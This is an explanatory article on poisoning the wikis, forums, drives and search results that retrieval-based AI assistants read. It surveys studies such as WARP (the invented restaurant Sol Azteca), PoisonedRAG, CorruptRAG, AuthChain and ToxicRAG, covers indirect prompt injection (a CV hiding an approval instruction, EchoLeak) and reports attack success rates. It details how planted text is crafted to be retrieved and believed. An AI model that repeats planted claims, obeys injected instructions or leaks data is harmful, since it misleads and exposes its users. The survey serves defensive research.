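# Poisoning the wikis, shared drives, code repositories and search results that AI assistants read

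## How does text from an editable shared source reach an AI assistant's answer?

Many AI assistants answer questions using both their training and text they fetch from outside when the user asks. An assistant that works this way is a retrieval system. It usually uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which places the fetched passages in a language model's input before the model writes the reply. Much of the fetched text comes from editable shared sources, meaning wikis, forums, company drives, code repositories and other text that many people can change and many users' assistants read. Poisoning means planting text in such a source so that an AI system that reads it gives an answer, or takes an action, that the attacker chose.

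In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) asked Co-STORM for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas. Co-STORM is an open-source deep-research agent, a system that runs many searches for one question and writes a report with citations. Its ordinary report named real restaurants, including Matt's El Rancho, Suerte and El Naranjo. The researchers then added one sentence of about a dozen words, promoting a nonexistent restaurant called Sol Azteca, to the text that the agent received from a page on r/austinfood, a Reddit forum. The new report called Sol Azteca "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page. The researchers made the change by intercepting the search results on their way to the agent, without posting anything on Reddit.

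### From a forum comment to an answer

If an attacker had posted the sentence, writing it would have been the easy step. Anyone with a Reddit account can reply to a thread but cannot change what others wrote, while a visitor to Wikipedia can rewrite existing text. The attacker needs no special access to either site and does not have to guess how users will phrase the question.

A search engine's crawler then has to revisit the page and copy it into the index. If a moderator deletes the comment before the crawler returns, the attack fails. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long the crawler takes to return or what share of such comments moderators would catch. They also assumed in their simulation that the search engine would choose the planted sentence for its snippet, the extract of about 25 words shown with each result. A real comment far down a long thread might never appear in the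 snippet.

A snippet is short enough to use whole, but longer documents have to be split into chunks, short pieces that the system indexes and retrieves separately. OmniThink, another agent in the same tests, splits full pages into chunks of about 1,000 characters. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to the company's document-search service, gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens (words or fragments of words), with 400 tokens of overlap between one chunk and the next. With that much overlap, a sentence planted in a long file would almost always appear in two chunks.

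The system computes an embedding for each chunk and for the question. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the text's meaning. Systems commonly measure how close two embeddings are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. OpenAI's guide compares three candidate sentences with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no keywords with the question but has a similarity score of 65 percent. A sentence about eating a moon cake has the highest keyword overlap of the three, 40 percent, but a similarity score of only 28 percent. Planted text therefore doesn't need to contain the user's words, but it does have to be on the same subject.

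The search system ranks the chunks and passes on only a few. OpenAI's service returns at most ten results by default. A developer can raise that limit to 50, set a minimum score or blend in keyword matching. An older file-search tool from OpenAI also rewrites the question, splits it into several searches and re-sorts the results before it passes up to 20 chunks to the model. In the restaurant case, Google's search did the ranking. The attacker's sentence did not need to rank well itself, because the thread was already among the results thanks to what other people had written in it.

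Text that ranks high enough goes into the model's input, along with the question and the developer's instructions. In each round of research, Co-STORM joins the text from all its results and truncates the combined text at 1,000 words. An item enters the notes for the final report only if one of Co-STORM's component agents cites it.

The model then writes its answer, but it does not use everything it receives. In tests with one altered page, the invented name appeared in 38 to 51 percent of the reports whose agent had received it. When the name did appear, the model supplied its own phrasing. The planted sentence only urged diners to choose Sol Azteca, but the agent called it "highly recommended", which suggests that other people had approved of the place.

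### Stored knowledge bases and live search

Assistants get outside text by two main routes. One is a stored knowledge base, a collection of documents that somebody loads and the system chunks, embeds and indexes before any question arrives. An assistant that answers from a company's files may work this way. An attacker with ordinary editing rights can change a document before the system indexes it, or add a new one. Somebody with deeper access could alter the index itself or the retriever, which picks the chunks. Because the index holds copies, an edit has no effect until the system indexes the file again. Deletions can also lag, and OpenAI warns that results may include content from a removed file for a short period.

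The other route is live web search, in which the model runs searches while it works on the question. OpenAI's web search tool lets reasoning models run a search, open a page and search within it. AWS's *Web Search*, the documentation of a similar tool from Amazon's cloud business, describes a search operation that returns titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch operation that returns the content of a page. These tools don't always read the current version of a page. The AWS tool fetches from a stored snapshot of the web, and OpenAI's tool has live access by default but also a cache-only setting. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* retrieves the full text of a page, but it also caches results, which may not match the current version. The model may therefore not see a planted sentence until some time after it is added, and may still see it after it is removed.

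On this route the attacker can edit a page that already ranks well, as in the restaurant case, or publish a new page and try to push it up the rankings. It matters a good deal whether the model then sees the snippet or the whole page. Thirteen planted words make up about half of a typical snippet. In their full-page tests, Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of Reddit threads with a median length of about 1,000 words. The planted text made up 0.5 to 3.9 percent of everything the agents retrieved, and this smaller share weakened the attack somewhat but did not stop it. The three open-source agents normally get only snippets from Reddit because Reddit blocks their simple page requests.

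Some tools narrow the search results further before the model reads them. The basic version of Anthropic's web search loads every result into the model's input, while in newer versions the model first writes and runs code that filters the results for relevance. Developers can also exclude whole sites. OpenAI lets them block up to 100 domains, and its sample code for a question about a diabetes drug blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

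Researchers have concentrated on the earliest point of entry. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from the outside source to the delivered response into six stages and sorts 64 papers on attacks by where the attacker first acts. The attacker plants content before retrieval in 42 of them and tampers with the query, the ranking or the retriever in only five.

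### False claims and planted instructions

Sol Azteca is a case of false-content poisoning, in which the model repeats a planted claim as fact. Planted text can also carry an instruction, which the model follows as if its user or developer had given it. This is called indirect prompt injection, and Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier discussion of prompt injection had mostly assumed an attacker who types directly to the model. The paper showed that someone with no access to the assistant could place instructions where it was likely to retrieve them, and demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion engines. Besides wrong answers, such attacks can lead to theft of the user's data and calls to other software that the user never asked for.

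*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it for interview. The model is supposed to assess this text as part of the CV, but it may follow the instruction instead.

Text from a shared source can act as an instruction because a language model receives its instructions and its source text in one stream of tokens and predicts what comes next. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers fixed it by passing commands and data separately, so that data could not run as a command. David C argues that language models lack this separation and that the weakness may never be completely fixed.

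Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the point mathematically. Take the numbers by which a model represents a piece of text, and try to tell from them alone whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, when both are equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method can reach is

½ × (1 − TV)

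where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Perfect sorting requires no overlap at all. For single tokens there is always some, since "you" or "write" gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. For the model's later layers, which take context into account, Pant and colleagues assume overlap and do not prove it. Their result, then, rules out a guarantee under that assumption, and it leaves open how often a given model will go wrong. It also does not apply to designs that enforce the separation from outside, for instance with a separate program that decides which tools the model may use.

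Chat systems wrap text in tags that label it as coming from the system, the user and so on, and OpenAI assigns each instruction an authority level that its models should respect. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as the text they label. The experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) wrapped identical web text in five different role tags to measure how models internally represent who is speaking. Injected text could take on the internal representation of the role it imitated, and with it that role's privileges. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and role labels as useful practice that creates no hard security boundary. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining prompt injection* that training models to rank their sources gives them a preference among those sources but does not partition them.

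A preference is still useful. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found that models obeyed planted instructions less often when they received a web page with its structure intact than when they received it as plain text. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) aims to train a firmer distinction into the model. It describes a format that puts every instruction and every piece of data in its own typed, identified block, and has the model execute only what an explicit call names.

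None of this would have kept Sol Azteca out of the report. A model that never obeyed an instruction in retrieved text could still treat a claim in it as true, since retrieval systems are largely meant to base answers on the text they retrieve. Grammar also doesn't settle whether poisoned text works as an instruction to the model or as a claim. The Sol Azteca sentence was an imperative, but it addressed diners, and the agent passed it on as advice.

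### Retrieval and training

Attackers can also poison training data, the text from which developers build a model. The planted text then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, and deleting the original page afterwards does not change them back. Poisoning at retrieval leaves the model unchanged. Xu and colleagues stress that the attacker need not touch the model or the prompt that the user sees. The attack can start working as soon as a system indexes or fetches the text, and it can end when the text and its copies are gone. However, Greshake and colleagues point out that an injected instruction may cause an assistant to copy it into long-term memory, and removing the web page would not delete that copy. The same wiki edit could in principle poison both retrieval and training if a developer later trains a model on that wiki.

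### Who can write, who checks, who reads

Editable shared sources vary widely in how open they are. The table gives the usual arrangement, but individual sites, companies and projects set their own rules.

| Source | Who can write | Who reviews | Whose assistants read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wiki | Almost anyone, including changes to existing text | Volunteer editors, mostly after publication | Anyone's, through web search or stored copies |
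| Forum | Anyone with an account, by adding posts | Moderators and automated filters, mostly after publication | Anyone's, through web search |
| Shared drive | Staff and guests with editing rights | Often nobody except the file's owner | Those of the organisation's own staff |
| Code repository | Maintainers; on public projects, outsiders can propose changes and post comments | Maintainers review code changes; comments usually appear at once | Coding assistants of people who work on the project or use its code |
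| Search results | Anyone who can publish or edit a page that ranks | The search engine filters spam but does not check most claims | Any assistant that searches the web |

Search results are mainly a channel through which text from public wikis, forums and repositories reaches assistants, even if their users never visit those sites. Far fewer people can edit a shared drive than Wikipedia, but the drive may have nobody assigned to check edits.

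Text in a shared source combines persistence with reach. Persistence is how long the text can go on influencing answers, through the original or through copies in an index or cache, without further action by the attacker. Reach is the number of answers or users it affects. OmniThink, for example, retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 different product-comparison questions, so anyone able to add text to that page would have had a chance to influence all 11 reports. An attacker could instead email the text to one victim. Greshake and colleagues class email as active delivery, in contrast to passive delivery through sources that an assistant retrieves. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, is an example of active delivery. By Rijo's account, one crafted email could make the assistant leak data. Such an email may sit in a mailbox for a long time, but it threatens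 only those whose assistants can read that mailbox.

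## How much planted text changes an answer drawn from a document collection?

Researchers can measure poisoning most exactly on a stored knowledge base, because they can add text to their own copy and count how many answers change. Most of this work builds on *PoisonedRAG*, by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024). The attacker in that paper picks a question and a wrong answer, for instance "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and adds a few texts to a collection of millions. The attacker cannot read the collection or question the model.

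### Two conditions

Write s(Q, T) for the similarity score of passage T with the question Q. Since only the k highest-scoring passages reach the model, a single planted text P gets through only if

s(Q, P) > sₖ(Q)

where sₖ(Q) is the score of the k-th best clean passage. Zou and colleagues call this the retrieval condition. Their generation condition is that a model reading P gives the attacker's answer R:

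LLM(Q, {P}) = R

In the second formula, P is the only passage the model reads. In practice the model may also read k − 1 clean passages that contradict P, so a text can meet both conditions and still fail.

The conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question scores very high but contains no answer, while a text that states the false claim well may not score high enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text from two parts, one to get it retrieved and one of about 30 words to state the claim. A language model writes the claim, and the researchers check that a model reading only that part gives the wrong answer. For the retrieval part, an attacker who has a copy of the retriever can use it to compute wording that scores higher. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself, since no text is more similar to it. Using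 the question worked about as well as computing the wording.

Zou and colleagues used three standard question sets, each with its own document collection. Natural Questions has 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, has 5,233,329 from the same source. MS-MARCO has 8,841,823 passages from web pages. They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each set, added five planted texts per question and had the system retrieve five passages for each question. They tested eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and several versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. An attacker with no knowledge of the retriever got the system to give the attacker's chosen answer to 88 to 99 percent of the questions, depending on the model and the question set.

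Both parts of the planted text mattered on Natural Questions. Text that only repeated the question, which helps it get retrieved, succeeded 3 percent of the time, and text that only made the false claim succeeded 69 percent of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the claim alone succeeded for every question, so ordinary false prose on the right subject can be enough.

### Five texts among millions

The model reads only five retrieved passages, so the planted share of the whole collection is a misleading measure. Five texts in a collection of 2,681,468 make up about 0.00019 percent of it, but in the Natural Questions test planted texts filled 96 percent of the slots the model read. To fill all five slots, even the lowest-scoring planted text has to outscore the best clean passage. This usually happened, leaving the model no clean passage to read.

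Enlarging the collection made little difference. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, nearly eight times as many, and it still succeeded for 94 to 100 percent of the questions. The share of retrieved texts that were planted mattered much more. The next table gives the attack's success rate, in percent, when the researchers fixed how many of the five texts the model read were planted.

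| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54 | 44 |
| 2 | 76 | 64 | 65 |
| 3 | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| 4 | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

One planted text still changed the answer about half the time when it appeared alongside four clean passages. The clean passages do not all support the right answer, which helps explain this result. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge the relevance of the top five clean passages for 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. For most questions, fewer than three passages were relevant. A planted text that answers the question directly may therefore compete with only one or two relevant passages.

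### Down to a single text

Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who has to outnumber the correct passages needs more resources and is more likely to be detected. They limited the attacker to one planted text per question, again with five passages retrieved. Under that limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 52 to 83 percent of the questions on four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, and their own attack, CorruptRAG, for 84 to 98 percent.

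A CorruptRAG text presents the correct answer as out of date and the attacker's answer as current, which discredits competing texts as well as contradicting them. One version follows a fixed pattern, while in the other a language model rewrites the text as fluent prose, which is meant to mislead the system on related questions too. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand.

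When Zhang, Chen and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30, leaving the planted text with one slot in 30, the attack's success rate stayed about the same. But the success rate of PoisonedRAG's texts on HotpotQA fell from 99 to 41 percent when the system retrieved 50 passages, five of them planted. So the share of slots matters a lot for a plain false claim, but much less for a text that gives the model a reason to disbelieve the other passages.

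*One Shot Dominance* (2025) supports this with a different design, AuthChain. An AuthChain text covers everything the question mentions and how those things connect, attributes the false answer to a suitable institution, and gives it a recent date. With one text per question, the attack succeeded for 87.0 percent of questions on HotpotQA, 81.5 percent on MS-MARCO and 77.8 percent on Natural Questions, averaged across six models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.

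A further experiment in the paper tested the effect of apparent authority separately. The researchers took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, changed the answer in genuine documents, and mixed these with documents that had the correct answer. GPT-4o gave the false answer to 17.9 percent of the questions when half of the documents were correct, and to 2.5 percent when three-quarters were correct. When the researchers added authority claims to the false documents, these figures rose to 55.5 and 46.1 percent. The extra correct documents therefore reduced false answers by only about nine percentage points, whereas they had almost eliminated them when the false documents made no authority claims.

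A CorruptRAG text claims that the old answer is outdated without explaining what changed. In *ToxicRAG* (September 2026), Lu, Li and colleagues instead plant text that acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it and names several authorities that supposedly accept the new one. The attack succeeded for 86 to 91 percent of questions on Natural Questions, 74 to 80 percent on HotpotQA and 61 to 63 percent on MS-MARCO.

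These figures call for more caution than the earlier ones. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed only 115 to 127 of the collection's clean passages alongside 100 planted texts, so almost half of what they indexed was poison. The MS-MARCO test, with 9,139 clean passages, is closer to a real collection, and it had the lowest success rate. For about a third of the MS-MARCO questions, no planted text reached the top five, which accounts for most of the failures.

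Lu and colleagues also report that ToxicRAG matches or beats the strongest earlier attack in every comparison, with leads of 0 to 11 percentage points. But each figure comes from a single run, and the questions may have differed between attacks. The same nominal setting, Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions with the same retriever, gives 88 percent in the main comparison and 71 percent in a later comparison of retrievers. That 17-point gap is larger than any of the leads, so it isn't clear that ToxicRAG is the stronger attack. The study adds one more form of declarative text that contains no instruction to the model and misleads small models most of the time once they read it.

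### The same text in four systems

Nearly all of these tests used the simplest kind of system, which searches once and answers once. Zou and colleagues also tested an agent that could search repeatedly, and PoisonedRAG's success dropped to between 52 and 72 percent. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) compared four system designs using the same model, GPT-5-mini, the same collection of about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and the same 921 questions from Natural Questions. Before any text was planted, the top ten search results for every question included a passage with the right answer. Korn then planted one text per question, using the fluent version of CorruptRAG.

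The four designs work as follows:

- The plain system reads the top ten passages and answers.
- The agentic system decides for itself when to search, what to search for and when to stop.
- In the debate system, ten copies of the model each read one passage and argue over several rounds, after which another copy writes the answer.
- The recursive system takes in every passage from all the articles that a broad search finds, typically about 2,600 passages, and writes code to inspect and compare them.

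The table shows how often each design answered correctly without an attack, and how often the attacker's answer replaced a correct one. Korn had a model write the ordinary false passage without trying to ensure that it would be retrieved. For that passage, the table counts only the cases in which it reached the system.

| Design | Correct without attack | Success of a CorruptRAG text | Success of an ordinary false passage |
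|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |

The plain, agentic and recursive systems were equally accurate on clean text, but their vulnerability differed by up to 57.5 percentage points. An attack's success rate against a plain system therefore can't be generalized to all AI assistants. The plain system gave the right answer and warned the reader about the contradiction in at most 7.5 percent of cases. Korn estimates that the true figure is about half that, because the model that classified the answers overcounted such warnings.

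CorruptRAG texts did better than ordinary false passages for two reasons. The system retrieved them almost every time, against about 61.5 percent for the ordinary passages in the three designs that read ten passages per search. They were also more persuasive. To separate the two, Korn took the questions for which the system had retrieved both kinds of text and compared the success rates on those alone:

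content effect = success of CorruptRAG text − success of ordinary passage

retrieval effect = total difference over all questions − content effect

For the plain system, the total difference was 50.2 points, of which 32.2 came from content and 18.0 from retrieval. For the agentic system, content accounted for 30.2 of 34.5 points. Searching again evidently helps against an ordinary error, because the agent can find other passages that disagree with it, but helps less against a text that explains the disagreement away. When the agentic system gave the wrong answer, it repeated CorruptRAG's language about outdated sources or newer data 63 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the plain system.

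The recursive system may resist because it compares passages systematically, or simply because one planted text is lost among 2,600 passages, and Korn's experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. The system also took a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 for the plain system and 11.0 for the agentic one. The debate system gave no definite answer to 41.4 percent of questions even with no planted text. Korn's version of it also departs from the original design, so its figures are weak evidence about debate as a method.

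### When every planted statement is true

All the attacks so far depend on a false claim. In October 2026 Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, studied what they call stance poisoning, in which the attacker adds accurate documents that argue for only one side. They used 210 controversial questions that have no generally accepted answer. A separate model classified each answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the stance score is the average over the n answers that expressed a classifiable stance:

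s = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The researchers left out refusals and blocked answers, which would otherwise have pulled the score towards zero and looked like neutrality. They planted supporting documents in one set of tests and opposing documents in another. When planted documents made up an average of 18.9 percent of a topic's documents from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on both sides, all four models' answers shifted towards the planted view. The shift grew at each of four increasing concentrations.

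That is a much heavier intervention than one text per question. But the attacker need not invent anything, and fact-checking each statement would find no error. Yang and colleagues propose balancing the evidence instead. They place a program between the retriever and the model that classifies the stance of the candidate documents and passes on two in favour, two against and one neutral, with an instruction to avoid bias. This brought the score closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350 in all eight combinations of concentration and direction, although the two smallest improvements were not statistically significant. Classifying 20 candidates on a graphics processor took about 1.5 percent of the time the model needed to write its answer, and about 16 percent on an ordinary processor.

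The remedy has limits. The score covers the whole set of answers, so a zero could result from strongly one-sided answers that cancel each other out. The program also cannot supply arguments that the collection lacks. The fixed quota gives each side two places regardless of the evidence, which suits a dispute about values better than a question on which the evidence points mostly one way.

### Laboratory assumptions

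The chance that an attack works outside the laboratory is the product of three probabilities: that the planted text gets into the index and stays there, that the system retrieves it, and that the model then gives the attacker's answer. In these experiments, the researchers measured the second and third but assumed the first was 1, because they wrote directly into their own copies of the collections, where no editor or moderator could remove the text. Zou and colleagues defend this assumption with an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents, but that estimate comes from research on poisoning training data. Lu and colleagues say their study does not address whether a real system would grant such access. Live web search also involves a search engine's crawling and ranking, which none of these experiments include.

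Most of the attacks also require the attacker to know the question, though its exact wording matters little. When Zou and colleagues rephrased the questions, PoisonedRAG's success on PaLM 2 fell from 91–99 percent to 79–93 percent. AuthChain lost at most six percentage points on any model and question set. Earlier conversation had a larger effect in *One Shot Dominance*, where three rounds of related dialogue before the question cut AuthChain's success on GPT-3.5 from 74–90 percent to 54–61 percent, perhaps because the dialogue contained support for the right answer.

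The attacker still has to predict what subject people will ask about, and each planted text has little effect on questions about other subjects. Zou and colleagues tested 1,000 questions that their planted texts did not target. With the simpler version of the attack, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3 percent of them, and none of its answers changed. An attacker who wants to affect every question about a company or a disease, however it is worded, needs either many texts or a different method.

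By Xu and colleagues' count, 31 of 64 attack papers target a range of unknown future questions or records instead of a fixed list, though this includes attacks that extract private data. They name GASLITE, which is designed to make text rank highly for unseen questions about a concept, and UniC-RAG, which spreads a small set of texts over many different questions. MIRAGE simulates the people who might ask and generates their likely questions, while Topic-FlipRAG is designed to shift the stance of answers across a topic. Some of these methods relax the assumption that the attacker knows the questions but add another assumption. GASLITE computes its text from the embedding model itself, and MIRAGE uses feedback from the system under attack.

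The short factual questions make scoring easy but may exaggerate the danger. Korn found that questions with short answers, typically about 15 characters, tended to be vulnerable in all four designs, while longer answers with several parts more often survived. The usual scoring method can also overcount, because it records a success whenever the attacker's answer appears in the output. It counted as a success a response in which GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and that Andrew Lloyd Webber composed it in reality. But the error is usually small. When Zou and colleagues read the answers themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97 to 92 percent.

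These studies may also understate the danger because many of their questions concern well-known facts that the model learned in training, which gives it some resistance to planted text. The model has no such protection when the question is about last week's product recall or a company's travel policy. None of the studies tested that kind of question directly.

These percentages can't be assumed to hold for the strongest assistants of late 2026. The newest model attacked in the studies of false answers is GPT-5-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Lu and colleagues published in September 2026 but tested only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Nor can a better model be assumed to be safer. On MS-MARCO, a single PoisonedRAG text succeeded for 47 percent of questions with GPT-3.5 and 25 percent with the more capable GPT-4o, but AuthChain succeeded for 74 percent with GPT-3.5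 and 84 percent with GPT-4o. The developer's methods may matter too. Korn cites RAG Security Bench, a comparison of 13 attacks and seven defences, which found that systems built on Anthropic's Claude were markedly more resistant than those built on other models.

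## Can one edit to a wiki or forum page steer assistants that search the web?

An attacker on the open web has to change a page that a search engine will return, without knowing how users will phrase their questions or what searches the assistant will run. The researchers in the knowledge-base experiments could instead write directly into the assistant's collection. Zhang and colleagues, whose tests produced the Sol Azteca report, found that the open-web attack is easier than it looks, because differently worded questions on one topic keep leading research agents to the same few pages, and members of the public can add text to many of those pages. Their attack, Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP), exploits this.

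### Pages that keep coming back

Zhang and colleagues chose 230 starting questions on 199 topics and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reword each one ten times. From the resulting 4,334 questions, they randomly drew 11 topic clusters containing 176 questions. The clusters include cancelling Xfinity internet service, finding brunch in Detroit and picking a dating app for divorced men over 50. The researchers had looked for topics on which people rely on community advice and manipulation could do harm, so their figures come from questions that favour an attacker and can't be generalised to all web questions.

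The researchers put the questions to Co-STORM, OmniThink and STORM, which Co-STORM builds on. User-generated content, meaning text the public posts on a platform, made up 16.7 percent of the addresses that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7 percent of STORM's and 23.4 percent of OmniThink's. Reddit supplied more than half of this content in each system. Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora together supplied less than a tenth, so the study is much better evidence about forums than about wikis.

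A large share of editable pages would not help an attacker much if every question led to different ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured each page's recurrence, the share of a topic's questions for which the agent retrieves it:

recurrence of a page = questions for which the agent retrieves the page / all questions in the cluster

The YouTube page that OmniThink retrieved for all 11 questions in the product-comparison cluster has a recurrence of 1. Most pages score far lower. The paper counts a page as recurring if it is retrieved for at least two questions in a cluster. STORM had 163 recurring user-generated pages, Co-STORM had 54 and OmniThink had 40. STORM had the most partly because it retrieves about 28 different pages per question, compared with 12.5 for Co-STORM and about 6 for OmniThink.

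The number of recurring pages varied widely by topic. STORM retrieved 48 for questions about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service, but only one for questions about weight-loss supplements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities' websites crowd out forums on that topic. Co-STORM and STORM had 37 recurring pages in common out of 181, although both used Google results from the same search service. One edit could therefore reach users of several agents, but an attacker who picked a page by watching one agent would often miss the others.

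### Thirteen words in a search result

As in the Sol Azteca case, the researchers altered search results before the agents saw them and did not change the live web. Their program added the planted text to a page's snippet only when the search had returned that page, so the agents' searches and the search engine's rankings were real.

The planted text was about 13 words promoting an invented product or service. For each topic, the researchers' basic attack added it only to the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in unaltered runs. They also tried adding it to the top three pages, and then to every page in the forum or other community that appeared most often.

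They recorded the exposure rate, which is the share of runs in which the planted text came back to the agent, and the mention rate, which is the share of reports that named the invented product. The conditional mention rate counts only the runs with exposure. No report named the product unless the agent had received the planted text, so the three are linked by a simple identity:

mention rate = exposure rate × conditional mention rate

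For Co-STORM with one altered page, this gives 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%. The table has the results for all three systems, in percent.

| System | Altered pages | Exposure | Conditional mention | Mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| Co-STORM | Three | 66.1 | 61.9 | 40.9 |
| Co-STORM | Whole community | 66.7 | 61.0 | 40.7 |
| STORM | One | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| STORM | Three | 87.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 |
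| STORM | Whole community | 90.3 | 56.9 | 51.4 |
| OmniThink | One | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |
| OmniThink | Three | 78.7 | 41.7 | 32.8 |
| OmniThink | Whole community | 86.4 | 23.1 | 20.0 |

The paper's abstract gives 38 to 51 percent as the share of reports that cite the planted text, a range that the results table lists as the conditional mention rate for one altered page. Over all runs, one altered page put the invented name into 22 to 37 percent of reports. Harold Triedman, one of the researchers, used the lower range in July 2026 when he told Indicator, an online publication about digital investigations, that success rates ran between 20 and 40 percent.

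Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure is the bottleneck. This is true of citations in Co-STORM, which cited the altered page every time it received it. But an advertiser or fraudster would care most about whether the product is named, and more was lost there after exposure than before it. With one altered page, all three systems were less likely to name the product after receiving the planted text than they were to receive the text at all. Altering more pages did not always help. When the researchers altered a whole community's pages, OmniThink received the planted text in 86.4 percent of runs but named the product in only 20.0 percent, slightly fewer than with a single page. Among the runs in which it received the text, it cited an altered page in 46.2 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for a single page, which suggests that its selection step discarded more of the text.

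The exposure figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers chose each target by watching the agents search on the same questions later used in the test, and the model that wrote the planted text saw most of those questions. An attacker would have to work from questions that only resemble the ones users later ask. But the researchers always put the text at the end of the page's existing content, and a popular comment near the top of a thread would be more likely to reach the model.

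### Design, topic and length

All three agents used the same search service and the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, so their results differ mostly because of their designs. Co-STORM adds every snippet it retrieves to its notes. STORM simulates several experts who research the question from different angles, and some of them ignored the planted text, so it cited the altered page in 72.5 percent of exposed runs. OmniThink compares embeddings and gives the model only the three chunks most similar to each section of the report. Although not designed as a defence, this step kept out some of the planted text, and OmniThink cited the altered page in 60.0 percent of exposed runs. Korn's comparison of four designs on a stored collection likewise found large differences between systems that shared a model.

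The topic mattered at least as much. The next table shows the conditional mention rate, in percent, for six of the topics when the researchers altered one page.

| Topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to AAA roadside assistance | 66.7 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| Brunch in Detroit | 88.9 | 70.0 | 30.0 |
| Dating apps for divorced men over 50 | 72.7 | 81.8 | 40.0 |
| Cancelling Xfinity | 41.2 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
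| Which cryptocurrency to buy | 30.0 | 0.0 | 22.2 |
| Roomba i3 or Dyson V15 | 14.3 | 18.2 | no exposure |

The model usually included an invented roadside service in its report but usually left out an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the roadside service blends into a discussion of alternatives, while the model avoids unfamiliar coins. The vacuum-cleaner result may simply reflect that a question about two named products gives the model little reason to mention a third.

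These topic figures are rough because seven of the 11 clusters contain only 11 questions each, and results varied between tests. With about 13 words planted on a page about cancelling Xfinity, Co-STORM's conditional mention rate was 41.2 percent in the main test and 72.2 percent in a separate test of text length. In the length test, eight words were usually too few for the agents to turn into a recommendation, and the rate was between 15 and 43 percent. At about 21 words, it reached 100 percent for Co-STORM and 89 percent for STORM. Increasing the length to as much as 131 words did not raise the rate further.

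In the test with full Reddit threads, the researchers altered three pages per topic. The conditional mention rate was 52.5 percent for Co-STORM, 40.6 percent for STORM and 29.7 percent for OmniThink. The paper lists these figures next to the snippet results for one altered page, which makes Co-STORM look unaffected. Compared with the snippet results for three altered pages, the rate was 9 to 12 percentage points lower for all three systems. The overall mention rate fell more, to between 18 and 31 percent. Most of Co-STORM's drop in that rate came from lower exposure, which was only 35.7 percent in this test.

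### Questions about unapproved supplements

After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of supplement forums said such attacks were already under way. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (June 2026) reported their complaint that peptide sellers were spamming Reddit to reach AI chatbots. Zhang and colleagues then ran a larger test using Reddit posts from the previous two years in which people were deciding whether to take a substance. They kept the posts about compounds with little good evidence behind them and had a model rewrite each one as a question for a research agent. Most of the 460 resulting questions were about substances that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved for the use being considered. The planted text promoted a compound that does not exist.

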